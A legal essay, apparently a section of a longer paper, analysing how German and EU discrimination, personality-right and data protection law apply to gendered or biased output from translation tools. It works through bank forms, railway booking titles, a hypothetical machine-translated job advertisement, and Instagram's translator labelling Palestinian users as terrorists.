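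The interest is plausible, but people want different things. Some women want the feminine form to be visible, because a neutral word lets readers go on imagining a man. Other people want their gender left out, either because it is irrelevant to their work or because neither form suits them. Translating the Turkish *o* as "they" satisfies the second group but does little for the first. Letting the user choose comes closest to serving both, although the user is often not the person the text describes.

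## Masculine forms and wrong titles in two German disputes

In a German translation, an "account holder" can be a *Kontoinhaber* (masculine) or a *Kontoinhaberin* (feminine), and a formal letter to "Dr Weber" normally begins with *Herr* (Mr) or *Frau* (Ms). Translation tools tend to choose the masculine. No German court seems to have ruled on a tool's choice yet, but customers have sued companies over the same words in the companies' own forms or websites. One lost against her savings bank in 2018, and another won against the national railway in 2022.

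### The savings bank's forms

Pearson (2018), in *German court says women not discriminated by male words*, reports that in the 1990s Marlies Krämer refused to own a passport until she could sign it as *Inhaberin*, the feminine form of "holder". She later sued her savings bank in Saarbrücken for forms that also used the feminine. The bank's forms used masculine nouns such as *Kontoinhaber* ("account holder") and had no feminine versions, though the bank called her *Frau* in conversation and in individual letters. Two lower courts dismissed her claim, and in March 2018, when she was 80, she lost again at Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (Federal Court of Justice).

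In *VI ZR 143/17* (2018), the Bundesgerichtshof considered several possible grounds for the customer's claim against her savings bank. One was a Saarland equality act that requires public offices to use gender-neutral nouns in their forms or, failing that, both the feminine and the masculine. The judges agreed that the savings bank, as a public institution, had to follow this rule, but they read it as giving customers no right to enforce it in court.

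They then turned to the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), which implements the EU directives in German law. Krämer had to show that the bank treated her less favourably than a man. To decide this, the judges asked how a reasonable outsider would understand the forms, not how Krämer did. They held that in common usage a masculine noun can refer to a person of any sex, much as the feminine noun *die Person* can refer to a man. They acknowledged that critics have objected to this usage since the 1970s, and that some people no longer find it as inclusive as they once did. Their main evidence that it was still common came from legislation. The German constitution uses generic masculines, and the statute on payment accounts calls every customer a *Kontoinhaber*. If the word includes women, a woman who receives the form gets the same treatment as a man.

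The judges rejected indirect discrimination and harassment for the same reason, adding that common usage expresses no disdain for people who aren't men. They dealt with EU law in a single sentence and didn't ask the EU's Court of Justice for its view.

Krämer had objected to masculine nouns in general rather than to a particular form. The judges therefore ruled only that a generic masculine is not a disadvantage by itself. They pointed out that a noun's meaning depends on the wording and context of the document, which leaves room for a different result where the context makes the noun refer to men.

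Krämer had another possible claim under the general personality right, which German courts derive from the constitution and which protects gender identity, among other things. According to the Bundesgerichtshof, nobody may address a person in a way that contradicts the gender role that person identifies with. The judges found no breach, because the bank called Krämer *Frau* whenever it addressed her individually, and because a generic masculine in a form does not describe anyone's gender. This suggests that a bank that addressed her as *Herr* would have had a much weaker case.

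### The objection to common usage

The main criticism is that the judges used the habits that discrimination law is supposed to correct as their standard for discrimination. Spangenberg (2018), in *Alltag oder Diskriminierung?*, argues that exclusion often takes the form of normal behaviour, so a practice isn't harmless merely because it is common. On this view, the court should have asked how masculine forms affect women rather than what grammar allows those forms to mean.

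Spangenberg cites experiments on this point. When researchers asked German speakers to name heroes of novels or famous musicians, people named men significantly more often if the question used the generic masculine than if it used neutral or paired forms. In a 2015 study of children aged 6 to 12, generic masculine job titles made girls less confident than boys that they could do typically male jobs. Spangenberg also questions the court's use of legislation as evidence. Much of German legal language dates from between 1871 and 1900, when nearly everyone who did legal business was a man and a married woman had limited power to make contracts. More recently, the federal government and more than half of the states have adopted rules favouring gender-fair wording.

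The experiments are good evidence that many readers think of men when they read a generic masculine, but weaker evidence that it disadvantages women at a bank. Spangenberg infers that masculine forms reinforce the idea that the typical customer is a man, and that women may therefore feel slighted or get less respectful service. None of the studies measured this among bank customers. A claimant today would do better with evidence of how the bank's forms affect the people who fill them in, for example that women misunderstand a clause or give up on an application. Since *CHEZ* did not require a serious disadvantage, even a modest measured effect might be enough for indirect discrimination.

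In 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear Krämer's complaint. It considered the complaint inadmissible because she had not given sufficient reasons for it, so it did not decide whether the generic masculine is constitutional. The 2018 judgment therefore still stands, but its test is based on common usage, so the result can change if usage changes.

### The railway's two titles

Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, used to sell tickets online only to customers who chose *Herr* (Mr) or *Frau* (Ms). The chosen title then appeared on tickets, invoices and delay notices. A non-binary customer sued the railway's sales company, seeking an order against the practice and at least €5,000 in compensation. The anti-discrimination group BUG supported the lawsuit and describes it in *Trans people fight back against address with wrong gender pronouns and titles*.

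The claim relied on a 2017 decision about the birth register, in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution's ban on sex discrimination also protects people who are permanently neither male nor female. That decision concerned the state, and the lawsuit tested what it meant for a company.

The Frankfurt Regional Court ruled in December 2020 that the railway had violated the customer's personality right and ordered it to stop. It refused compensation and found no discrimination under the AGG. According to Gather (2021), in *Anti-Diskriminierung im Zivilrechtsverkehr am Beispiel der „Dritten Option“*, the court thought the customer's title had nothing to do with the railway's service, and that the customer had suffered no disadvantage because they got the contract on the usual terms. That left the personality right as the basis for compensation. German courts award money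 for violating that right only when the violation is especially serious, and the court didn't think a wrong title was serious enough.

Gather considers this reasoning barely tenable. Customers could not buy a ticket on the site without choosing one of the titles, so the title was a condition of getting the service. The AGG also covers every stage of a contract, from first contact to final invoice, and forbids any less favourable treatment, not only refusals and worse terms. Unlike men and women, the claimant had no suitable title to choose. If the AGG applies, the court doesn't need to find a serious violation to award compensation and only has to decide the amount. Gather predicted that this part of the judgment would not survive an appeal.

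In June 2022 the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court awarded the customer €1,000. The court based the payment on a breach of the ban on discrimination, according to its press release, quoted in Lindloff (2022), *Monetary compensation if "Herr" or "Frau" is mandatory*. Both Frankfurt courts that heard the case ordered the railway to stop, but only the higher court found discrimination.

The railway then tried to bring the case before the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. In *X ZR 71/22* (2024), the court rejected this attempt because it found no issue of fundamental importance, and it gave no detailed reasons. The €1,000 award became final, but the court has not itself said that a missing title option is discrimination.

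A second non-binary customer brought almost the same claim. In August 2021 the regional court again ordered the railway to stop and refused compensation. The customer appealed but later withdrew the appeal. The higher court dismissed the railway's own appeal because it cited the wrong case number and date, but the Bundesgerichtshof's *X ZB 4/22* (2023) revived it. The final outcome does not seem to have been published.

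Another higher court, in Karlsruhe, took a middle position in December 2021. According to HÄRTING's *OLG Karlsruhe on gender discrimination when online shopping*, the claimant had ordered clothes from a website that offered only two titles, and the court found both discrimination and a violation of the personality right. It made no order against the shop, because the shop had by then added a neutral option. It also refused the €2,500 the claimant had asked for (Handelsverband Bayern, *Kontaktformular*), because it did not consider the disadvantage severe enough for compensation. Refusing compensation is hard to reconcile with Gather's reading of the AGG and with the award in Frankfurt six months later.

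The Frankfurt award also matters for the argument about unequal quality in translation services. The regional court reasoned that a customer who gets the contract on the usual terms has suffered no disadvantage. A translation company would say much the same to an engineer whose biography refers to her as "he". The higher court did not accept this reasoning. Its judgment concerns German law and a compulsory form, so it doesn't settle the engineer's case, but it supports the view that the way a company addresses a customer is part of the service.

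An Austrian equality commission went further, finding both discrimination and gender-related harassment. A bank had offered a non-binary customer only *Herr* and *Frau* as titles and had kept the wrong one after the customer complained. The opinion, published by the legal database Jusline, does not bind courts.

### What data protection law adds

People addressed with the wrong title have separate rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). To use them, they don't have to compare themselves with someone who was treated better or show that an equality directive covers their situation. In two 2025 judgments, the Court of Justice explained what the GDPR requires when a company or authority records someone's gender.

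*Mousse* (C-394/23), from January 2025, is the French counterpart of the Deutsche Bahn case. ECC Netherlands' *Court of Justice* reports that Mousse, a French association, complained to the national privacy authority that the railway SNCF made customers choose a title. The authority rejected the complaint, Mousse went to court, and the French Council of State referred the case to the Court of Justice. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may collect only the data it needs. The Court held that a railway doesn't need a passenger's title to perform the contract, since it can carry people without knowing their gender and can write to them in inclusive language.

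SNCF also relied on its "legitimate interest" in personalised communication, which the GDPR sometimes accepts as a reason for using data. The Court did not accept it here. European Newsroom's *EU's top court upholds privacy of railway customers' gender on ticket* notes that the company had not told customers what that interest was. Customers' rights can also outweigh it. ILGA-Europe's *Joint statement welcoming CJEU judgment to halt unlawful gender title collection* stresses that, according to the Court, using titles can create a risk of discrimination based on gender identity. ILGA-Europe's *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets* reports that the Council of State applied the judgment in July 2025 and ruled that SNCF could no longer make customers choose a title.

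In *Deldits* (C-247/23), decided in March 2025, Hungary had granted asylum to an Iranian transgender man but registered him as a woman. The authority refused to correct the entry without proof of gender reassignment surgery. The Court held that he could rely on the GDPR's right to have inaccurate data corrected. An authority may ask for reasonable evidence that an entry is wrong, but it may not insist on surgery. The Court added that accuracy depends on why the authority collected the data. If the purpose is to identify a person, the relevant fact seems to be the gender in which the person lives, not the one recorded at birth.

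Neither case involved translation, but their reasoning applies fairly easily when a tool misgenders someone identified in the text. If a clinic addresses Ms Weber as *Herr Weber* in a German letter and files a copy, it has recorded something false about her. She could ask the clinic to correct the copy, and complain to the data protection authority if it refused. She could also claim compensation for distress. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that such claims have no minimum level of seriousness, although the claimant must prove actual harm. They are therefore easier to bring than German personality-right claims, where only serious violations lead to payment. The clinic might reply that a greeting is a courtesy and not a record of her gender, and no court has decided that point for a translated letter.

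*Mousse* and *Deldits* have opposing implications for translation tools. A tool can write *Frau* reliably if it has data showing that the recipient is a woman, so a company might want to record every customer's gender. But under *Mousse*, it generally can't require customers to provide it. In *Zur Pride Week geschlechtliche Vielfalt ist auch ein Datenschutzthema* (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) says a company may ask for a title as long as customers can decline to answer, and should use a neutral greeting for those who do. For a translation tool, this would mean writing *Guten Tag Kim Weber* when it has no title, instead of guessing.

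### Three translated texts

If a bank ran its English forms through a translation tool and "account holder" became *Kontoinhaber* throughout, a German court would almost certainly follow the 2018 judgment and dismiss a woman's claim. The judges looked at how readers understand the word, so it makes no obvious difference that software chose it. The GDPR would not help her either, because a blank form contains no information about her. Courts in other EU countries can decide differently, and the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on generic masculines.

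The bank would be more exposed to a claim if the tool also changed the surrounding text. The English sentence "The account holder and their spouse must sign" could come out as *Der Kontoinhaber und seine Ehefrau müssen unterschreiben* ("The account holder and his wife must sign"). A reader could no longer take the noun as referring to everyone. Krämer did not put specific wording like this before the court, and a woman who challenged it would have a better case than Krämer did.

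Addressing a customer known to be a woman as *Herr* is more serious. Under the 2018 judgment, the personality right covers the form of address in individual letters, and the Frankfurt award suggests that the customer could also claim discrimination under the AGG. She could argue that a man who received the same letter would have got the right title. The bank could answer that this was an isolated mistake, and a court might well agree if the bank apologised and corrected the letter. A personality-right claim for money would probably fail after a single mistake, and an order to stop requires a risk that the mistake will happen again. But a tool with a masculine default is likely to repeat the mistake, and if the bank changes nothing after complaints, it can hardly argue that the next one is isolated.

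The same error in an employer's letter raises the same issues under the employment rules, but there is hardly any case law. In a Berlin case described by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a non-binary applicant had asked to be addressed neutrally but received a rejection with the wrong title in February 2026. The labour court dismissed the claim because it found that the applicant had not seriously wanted the job, and it did not decide whether the wrong title was a disadvantage.

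A booking page that requires one of two titles now carries the greatest legal risk of the three. It can violate the personality right and the AGG, as the Frankfurt and Karlsruhe judgments show, and it conflicts with *Mousse*. Translation can create this problem on a page that was lawful in English. If the original offers the neutral title "Mx" alongside "Mr" and "Ms", a tool may turn "Mx" into *Herr* or drop it because German has no established equivalent. Bundesverband Trans* reports that Ryanair added "Mx" after an out-of-court settlement (*Ryanair führt neutrale englische Anrede Mx Mixter nach außergerichtlicher Einigung ein*, 2025). A company that translates such a page should check that the neutral choice still exists in every language.

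The Frankfurt higher court gave Deutsche Bahn about six months, until the end of 2022, to change its booking process, but Lindloff notes that the company had to use a correct form of address in individual letters at once. The railway had argued that even an exception for one customer would mean changing many of its computer systems. A company with a faulty translation tool might get a similar period to fix its website, but it can correct a letter by hand the same day.

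### Inclusive spellings

A company could try to avoid all these problems by setting its tool to write inclusive German, for example *Kund:innen* for customers, where the colon signals that the word covers all genders. Private companies may generally do this. In a 2023 decision published by Gesetze Bayern, the Munich Higher Regional Court ruled on an employee's demand that a company stop sending him messages in gender-sensitive language. The court found that the AGG did not apply and that the messages did not violate his personality right, so his claim failed, as Krämer's demand for feminine forms had.

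Public bodies have less freedom. Since April 2024 Bavaria has prohibited its authorities, schools and universities from using spellings with a colon, asterisk or underscore inside a word. Hesse and Saxony have similar rules for parts of their public sectors. A Bavarian office that set its translation tool to produce *Kund:innen* would break the state's rule even if every reader preferred the spelling. These rules do not make the generic masculine compulsory, so the office could still use the paired form *Kundinnen und Kunden* or a neutral noun such as *Kundschaft* (clientele).

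Unlike a neutral noun, the paired form leaves out people who are neither women nor men. In Krämer's case, the Bundesgerichtshof noticed that Saarland's equality act has the same gap, since it allows paired forms where no neutral noun is available. The judges left open whether this gap is constitutional after the 2017 decision on the birth register. A neutral noun is therefore the safest choice for a public office in Germany wherever a natural one exists.

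## A machine-translated job advertisement

A hypothetical hospital company in Leipzig needs a managing director and a nurse. Its head office works in English, so someone there writes the advertisement in English, runs it through a translation tool and publishes the German version without checking it. No court seems to have ruled on a machine-translated job advertisement, but German courts have often ruled on the same kind of wording in advertisements that people wrote.

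| English original | German version as published |
|---|---|
| We are looking for a managing director and a nurse for our hospital in Leipzig. You have several years of experience and enjoy working in a team. | Für unser Krankenhaus in Leipzig suchen wir einen Geschäftsführer und eine Krankenschwester. Sie haben mehrere Jahre Berufserfahrung und arbeiten gern im Team. |

The English text doesn't specify a sex for either job. *Geschäftsführer* is the masculine form of "managing director", and *Krankenschwester* is the traditional word for a female nurse. A careful translator could have written *Geschäftsführung* (management) and *Pflegefachkraft* (qualified nursing staff), or added "(m/w/d)", which stands for male, female and *divers*, the German legal category for people who are neither. A woman applies to be managing director, a man applies for the nursing job, and the company rejects both.

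### The duty to advertise neutrally

German law has required gender-neutral job advertisements since 1980. The duty is now in section 11 of the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), which extends it to the Act's other protected grounds. Courts read an advertisement as reasonable and honest applicants would understand it, so what the employer meant to write doesn't matter at this stage.

The nursing job has a close precedent. *Vorsicht Falle* (Weis, 2007) describes a clinic operator that advertised for *Krankenschwestern* and *Altenpflegerinnen*, the feminine words for nurses and geriatric nurses. It rejected a man, and in 2001 the labour court in Bonn awarded him about €1,700. The AGG did not take effect until 2006, but the older rules also required gender-neutral wording.

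The precedent for the managing director job is a judgment of the Karlsruhe Higher Regional Court (OLG Karlsruhe), *Schadensersatz wegen nicht geschlechtsneutraler Stellenausschreibung* (2011). A company had advertised for a *Geschäftsführer*, and nothing else in the text indicated that women could apply. The court held that the word on its own is a masculine job title and that the advertisement breached the duty to advertise jobs in gender-neutral terms.

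### How the advertisement becomes evidence

The AGG sets no direct penalty for a biased advertisement. A rejected applicant has to claim that the employer turned them down because of their sex, and the advertisement then serves as evidence. Section 22 shifts the burden of proof, as EU law requires. If the applicant's facts make discrimination more likely than not, the employer must fully prove that only reasons other than sex led to the rejection. Sex only needs to have contributed to the rejection, even if it wasn't the main reason.

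Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, applied these rules to advertisements in two judgments, both titled *Urteil vom 23. November 2017*. In case 8 AZR 604/16, an engineer had applied to a securities trading firm that was looking for a *Software Entwickler (Java) (m/w)*. She demanded at least €10,000, partly because the firm said it had 65 *Mitarbeiter* (employees), a masculine noun. In case 8 AZR 372/16, apparently the same engineer claimed €5,000 from a shipping software company that had advertised for a *Softwareentwickler/in*.

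In both cases, the judges confirmed that an unlawful advertisement can raise a presumption of discrimination against a rejected applicant. The engineer lost because both advertisements were lawful. The "(m/w)" showed that the trading firm wanted women as well as men, and it also made *Mitarbeiter* neutral. In the other advertisement, the feminine ending "/in" was enough to include women. The Leipzig advertisement has no such marker. If the tool had added "(m/w/d)" after *Geschäftsführer*, the woman's claim would probably fail at this point.

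The 2017 judgments also show how small changes in translation can create problems on other grounds. An employer may ask for "very good" German, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht noted that asking for German as a mother tongue can indirectly discriminate on grounds of ethnic origin. An offer to join a "young dynamic team" can be direct age discrimination, but the court accepted "young and dynamic company" because it described the firm rather than its staff. A tool that turns "fluent German" into *Deutsch als Muttersprache*, or "company" into *Team*, could make a lawful advertisement unlawful.

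The woman in Leipzig therefore needs little more than the advertisement, her application and the rejection. In 2016 the Bundesarbeitsgericht stopped requiring claimants to show that they were objectively suitable for the job.

### What the employer can reply

In the Karlsruhe case, the company had 85 applicants, four of them women, and had invited one woman to an interview. It argued that this disproved any bias, and that it had rejected the claimant because she lacked experience in winning business. The court accepted neither argument. The invitation showed at most that the company had not discriminated against the woman it invited, and the claimant's lack of experience didn't rule out that her sex had also counted. The company had produced no written records of how it chose.

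The Leipzig company's best evidence would be records of the selection, such as the criteria and every applicant's scores. It would also help if the people who made the choice had seen only the English advertisement.

An employer can also admit that it wanted a man or a woman and defend that preference under section 8 of the AGG, which allows it if sex is an essential and decisive requirement for the job. In *Zur Rechtmäßigkeit einer geschlechtsspezifischen Stellenausschreibung im männerdominierten KFZ-Handel*, Ittner and Schaich discuss a car dealer whose sales and service staff were all men. It advertised for a saleswoman under the slogan *Frauen an die Macht!* ("Women to power!"), and in 2017 the regional labour court in Cologne accepted this. Ittner and Schaich think that the court gave too much weight to what customers might prefer, and that the dealer should have invited everyone to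 apply and said that it would prefer women among equally qualified applicants.

This defence is of little use to the company in Leipzig. If the company says the wording was a software error, it can hardly argue that it had good reasons for choosing that wording.

Employers often argue that the applicant never wanted the job and applied only to claim compensation. They have to prove this, and LArbG Nürnberg's *Urteil v. 23.01.2026* (2026), from Nuremberg's regional labour court, shows how difficult that is. A firm with eight employees had advertised for a *Sekretärin* (female secretary) and hired a woman. A man who had applied and received no answer sued. The firm said he had answered at least 290 job advertisements and made at least €250,000 from other claims, a figure he disputed. Other courts had already found some of his earlier claims abusive. The Nuremberg judges considered only this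 application, which mentioned relevant training and office experience, and they weren't convinced that money was his only motive.

### A mistake nobody intended

The Leipzig company will say that it never meant to exclude anyone. The Nuremberg firm similarly said that it had not wanted to keep men from applying and had not known that advertisements must be neutral. LArbG Nürnberg answered that ignorance of the law deserves no protection and that the degree of fault doesn't affect the amount of compensation.

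An apology may not help much. Another employer told a male applicant that its small, delicate parts were better suited to "nimble women's hands". The employer later said it obviously hadn't meant this seriously and apologised for the flippant wording, according to the first-instance judgment, ArbG Nürnberg's *Endurteil v. 10.01.2022* (2022). In LArbG Nürnberg's *Unmittelbare Benachteiligung wegen des Geschlechtes* (2022), the regional court still found direct discrimination and considered one and a half months' pay appropriate compensation.

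Unlike those two employers, the Leipzig company did not choose its own words. The closest precedent is again the Karlsruhe case, because outside recruiters had written that advertisement and OLG Karlsruhe still held the hiring company responsible. An employer that lets someone else advertise its job must check that the advertisement is lawful.

Software is not legally a third party, which seems to weaken the employer's position. The Leipzig company can't point to a professional who took on the translation, and it published the text under its own name. A German-speaking colleague could have spotted both words in a minute. Whether the company can recover its costs from the tool's developer is a separate question.

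The mistake may still matter as evidence. A gendered advertisement raises a presumption because it suggests what the employer had in mind when choosing an applicant. That inference is much weaker if the company can produce the neutral English original and show that a translation tool produced the German wording. A court could take this into account, since the Bundesarbeitsgericht says only that an unlawful advertisement *can* raise the presumption, and expects judges to weigh all the circumstances. But the original doesn't show how the company chose between the applicants, so a court would probably also want to see the selection records.

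### What the claims are worth

Under section 15 of the AGG, a rejected applicant can claim compensation for non-financial harm without proving fault. The court decides the amount, which must be high enough to deter employers. If the applicant would not have got the job anyway, the maximum is three months' pay.

LArbG Nürnberg treated two months' pay as the normal amount, then reduced it to one and a half because the firm was so small. At a salary of €3,000 a month, that came to €4,500. The lower court had awarded the man €3,000. The Nürnberg judges allowed a further appeal.

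The Karlsruhe claimant received one month's pay, €13,257.36. The court took into account that the advertisement had appeared twice and that she had needed to sue the recruiters for information before she could claim against the company. In the company's favour, it found no discrimination beyond the heading *Geschäftsführer*, and it considered one month's pay enough because the salary was high.

Suppose the Leipzig company pays its managing director €10,000 a month and a nurse €3,500. At two months' pay, the woman would receive €20,000 and the man €7,000. At the maximum of three months' pay, she would receive €30,000 and he would receive €10,500. The man has the clearer case, because *Krankenschwester* cannot refer to him, but the woman's claim is worth almost three times as much. Other women who applied to be managing director and other men who applied for the nursing job could bring similar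 claims.

An applicant who would have got the job without the discrimination can claim lost earnings too, but not the job itself. An employer doesn't have to pay lost earnings if it was not responsible for the breach, but a company that published a translation without reading it would struggle to show this. Applicants normally have two months after the rejection to demand compensation in writing, and then three months to sue.

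### Public statements without a rejected applicant

A woman who reads *Geschäftsführer* and decides not to apply cannot claim this compensation, even though the advertisement may have deterred more women than it attracted. The EU's Court of Justice has addressed this problem in several judgments on employers' public statements.

In *Feryn* (C-54/07), the 2008 case about the Belgian director who said he would not hire "immigrants", the Court reasoned that such a statement is likely to discourage people from applying. The statement also raises a presumption that the firm's hiring policy is discriminatory, which the firm can rebut by showing that it hires differently in practice.

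In 2020 the Court developed this into a fuller test in *NH v Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI* (C-507/18), which concerned an Italian lawyer's remarks on the radio. The statement must have a real, not hypothetical, link to the employer's recruitment policy. The lack of a current or planned vacancy does not settle the question, according to Law and Pluralism's *NH v. Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI*. The speaker must have a decisive influence on recruitment or be someone who "may be perceived as having" it, according to the Court's press release *Homophobic statements constitute discrimination in employment and occupation* (2020). The statement's content must show that the employer intends to discriminate. Courts must also consider the context, especially whether the statement was public.

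The Leipzig advertisement easily meets most of this test. It concerns two real vacancies, the employer published it, and anyone can read it. The software has no influence on hiring, but readers will take the text to be the employer's own words.

Intention is the difficult part. If it means what the company actually intended, an error that nobody noticed cannot show it. A court could instead ask what intention the text conveys to a reader. That would fit the concern in *Feryn* about people who are discouraged from applying, and the general rule in EU law that direct discrimination requires no bad motive. The Court of Justice didn't have to choose between these readings, because the Belgian director and the Italian lawyer had chosen their own words. Even on the second reading, *Geschäftsführer* is much weaker evidence than an announcement that the company won't hire women. *Krankenschwester*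 comes closer to an explicit exclusion, since it names only women.

The company's reaction could also matter. In *Asociația ACCEPT*, a 2013 case about a Romanian football club, the Court said that judges may consider whether an employer clearly distanced itself from a discriminatory statement. If the Leipzig company corrects the advertisement on the day it learns of the error, it can plausibly say that the wording never reflected its policy. That claim would be much less convincing if the company left the text online after complaints.

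In Germany it is also unclear who could bring such a claim. EU law allows, but doesn't require, member states to let associations sue without an identified victim, as Italy does. The AGG lets works councils and trade unions go to court over serious breaches in their own workplaces, but it gives equality organisations no general right to sue. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in 2017 that *Feryn* doesn't make it easier for individual claimants to prove their case.

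### The same words in a private chat

Suppose a student pastes the same English text into a general chatbot for practice and gets back the same words, *Geschäftsführer* and *Krankenschwester*. The Bundesarbeitsgericht defines a job advertisement as an employer's invitation to an unknown number of people to apply, so a chatbot's answer to one student is not a job advertisement. The developer isn't looking for a managing director or a nurse, so the answer has no link to its recruitment policy. Hacker and colleagues used the *Feryn* and *NH* test in the same way when they concluded that most stereotyped output is outside discrimination law. If someone at the Leipzig company had used the same chatbot, the German text would have become an advertisement only when the company published it.

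However, privacy doesn't protect an employer that is dealing with a real applicant. The remark about women's hands was part of a rejection addressed to one man. PTA IN LOVE's *Mann unerwünscht* reports that another man replied to an advertisement for a *Sekretärin* through a classifieds website's chat, and the advertiser told him that it wanted a woman. The regional labour court in Schleswig-Holstein accepted that a chat message can be a job application under the AGG, according to ADVANT Beiten's *Compensation claim for discrimination after applying for a job via eBay Classified* (2022).

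Whether a statement is public therefore matters mainly when there is no identified victim. Suppose the Leipzig company had a chatbot on its careers page, and a translation error made it tell a male nurse that the hospital was looking for a *Krankenschwester*. If the company then rejected him, he could use a saved copy of the chat much as he would use the advertisement.

### Why a bank form is different

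The company could argue that *Geschäftsführer* includes women, just as *Kontoinhaber* did on the savings bank's forms. OLG Karlsruhe considered this argument in 2011 and held that common usage is not decisive for job advertisements, even if people still often use masculine nouns for everyone. Legal commentators disagree on this point, and the Bundesgerichtshof, a higher court, gave common usage great weight in the savings bank case. But a woman gets her bank account whatever the form calls her, whereas an advertisement invites people to compete for a job, and the law specifically requires it to be neutral.

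The generic reading is also less plausible here because the Leipzig advertisement uses a feminine noun for the nurse. If it had used masculine nouns for everyone, it would have called the nurse a *Krankenpfleger*, so readers have good reason to think that the masculine noun for the managing director means a man. A masculine word that is lawful on a bank form can therefore be evidence of discrimination in a job advertisement.

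## An insult inserted by Instagram's translator

The German disputes all concerned ordinary words that a human might well have written. In October 2023, soon after Hamas attacked Israel and war began in Gaza, Instagram's automatic translation added "terrorists" to a profile whose owner had written only "Palestinian", a flag and a phrase praising God. Harassment law seems the natural response, although a claim would be harder to make because the error apparently didn't last long.

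### What appeared on the profile

Meta's Instagram lets users put a short description of themselves, or bio, on their profile. Readers can press "See translation" if the bio contains another language. The news site 404 Media reported on a user called ytkingkhan, whose bio consisted of the word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah* ("praise be to God"). Instagram translated this as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". When he removed everything except the Arabic phrase, the translation was "Thank God".

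He was not Palestinian, but he changed his bio to test an error that a friend, who did not want to be named, had noticed. After he posted about the result, the translation dropped the invented sentence about fighting but kept the insult. It now read "Palestinian terrorists", the flag and "Praise be to Allah".

His test shows that the Arabic phrase did not cause the error by itself, but he removed the word and the flag together, so it's unclear which of them did. 404 Media doesn't mention a test with another nationality, such as "Jordanian", in the same position.

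Meta apologised as soon as 404 Media contacted it. It said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations in some of our products". Arab News' *Instagram issue apology for labeling some Palestinian user-profiles as ‘terrorist’* (20 October 2023) reports that Meta blamed a bug. Neither account gives the number of profiles affected or the problem's exact duration.

Meta had not explained the cause six days after the apology, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suspected that the model had learned the association from online text where "terrorist" appeared near "Palestinian". Others suspected a disgruntled employee. The researchers could not be certain because Meta had not disclosed which model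 Instagram used.

No discrimination claim or ruling over the translation seems to have followed. The closest thing to official scrutiny came in December 2023, when the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Meta, describing the error and calling for protection against discrimination based on national origin and religion. None of the letter's twenty questions was about the translation, and most were about the removal of posts. The Intercept (2024) reported that much of Meta's reply repeated an earlier public statement. In a second letter in March 2024, Warren and Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the reply contained none of the information needed to judge how Meta treated Arabic or Palestinian content (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024).

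### Conduct, origin and dignity

If a Palestinian designer in Berlin had the same bio and a client pressed "See translation", the designer could claim harassment under the German law that implements the race directive. The directive lets member states define harassment in line with their own law and practice, so the result could differ elsewhere. Hacker and colleagues divide the definition into four elements: unwanted conduct, a link to a protected ground, violated dignity, and a hostile or degrading environment.

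The designer plainly didn't want the insult. Meta chose to run the translator and display its output on her profile, which seems enough to count as "conduct". The point remains unsettled, though, and Meta could argue that a sentence nobody wrote doesn't qualify.

The man who tested the error has a weaker claim, because he changed his bio to produce the translation and can hardly say that Meta imposed it on him. It matters less that he is not Palestinian. In *CHEZ*, the Bulgarian case about electricity meters, the Court of Justice held that the race directive could protect a shopkeeper who was apparently not Roma, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

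If "Palestinian" refers to an ethnic origin, the link to the protected ground is easy to show, because the translator attached the insult to that word.

The translation also seems to violate the designer's dignity. It associates her people with terrorism, and a client who can't read Arabic would think she had written it herself. Meta might point out that "fighting for their freedom" sounds sympathetic, but this makes things worse, because she now appears to approve of terrorism. Such mistakes can have serious consequences. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translator turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

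### Whether a brief error creates an environment

The fourth element is the hardest to prove. According to Hacker and colleagues, a hostile environment usually requires several acts, which must characterise the surroundings and amount to more than a nuisance. The directive's text doesn't mention repetition, so one very serious statement might be enough, for example if a company's translation software labelled a Palestinian employee a terrorist in a message to all staff. But German courts have set a high threshold. In 2009 the Bundesarbeitsgericht found that xenophobic graffiti in a workplace toilet, which the employer had not removed, did not create a hostile environment because it affected only a small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues call the judgment controversial and think the EU's Court of Justice might decide differently.

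They also argue that a demeaning output from a generative model is rarely a single act. The same model serves all its users, so a person who receives an insult has to assume that others will receive it or something similar. The wording varies between answers, but a model that has produced an insult once can do so again. They therefore think courts should presume repetition unless the developer and the deployer prove that the sentence was an "absolute outlier" that could not have occurred in any similar setting. No court seems to have adopted this proposal.

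The Instagram case fits the proposal well. The friend saw the error, the tester reproduced it, and "terrorists" remained when the rest of the translation changed. Meta would struggle to call the sentence an outlier, because its apology referred to "translations" in "some of our products". Hacker and colleagues treat a private conversation with a chatbot as a borderline case, but anyone who could see the bio could read this translation.

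Meta's best answer would be that a brief bug does not create an environment, however many people it affects. If a thousand users had the same bio, the translation may have insulted all of them, but each had one bad translation for two days. Hacker and colleagues themselves say that a harassing output must contribute to an environment that "significantly and persistently" affects people's well-being and dignity. The presumption helps to show that an output reached many users, but it does much less to show that the problem lasted, especially when the company has fixed it.

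Their reason for distinguishing the graffiti case is also weaker here. They argue that language is the core of a chatbot's service, while a toilet wall is only a small part of a workplace. But Instagram is mainly for sharing pictures and videos, and many users never press the translation button. The designer could reply that her bio is near the top of her profile and often the first thing a new client reads.

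She might also point to Meta's other measures at the time. According to Warren's first letter, which cites The Wall Street Journal, Meta normally hid comments when its software rated them at least 80 per cent likely to break the rules. After the Hamas attack, it lowered this threshold to 40 per cent in much of the Middle East, and then to 25 per cent for users in the Palestinian territories. Instagram also reportedly hid comments containing the Palestinian flag. Alongside these measures, the translation looks less like an isolated mistake. But the measures concerned comment moderation, Meta presented the lower thresholds as a temporary emergency response, and the lowest one did not apply to users in Berlin. She would have to show how the measures affected her.

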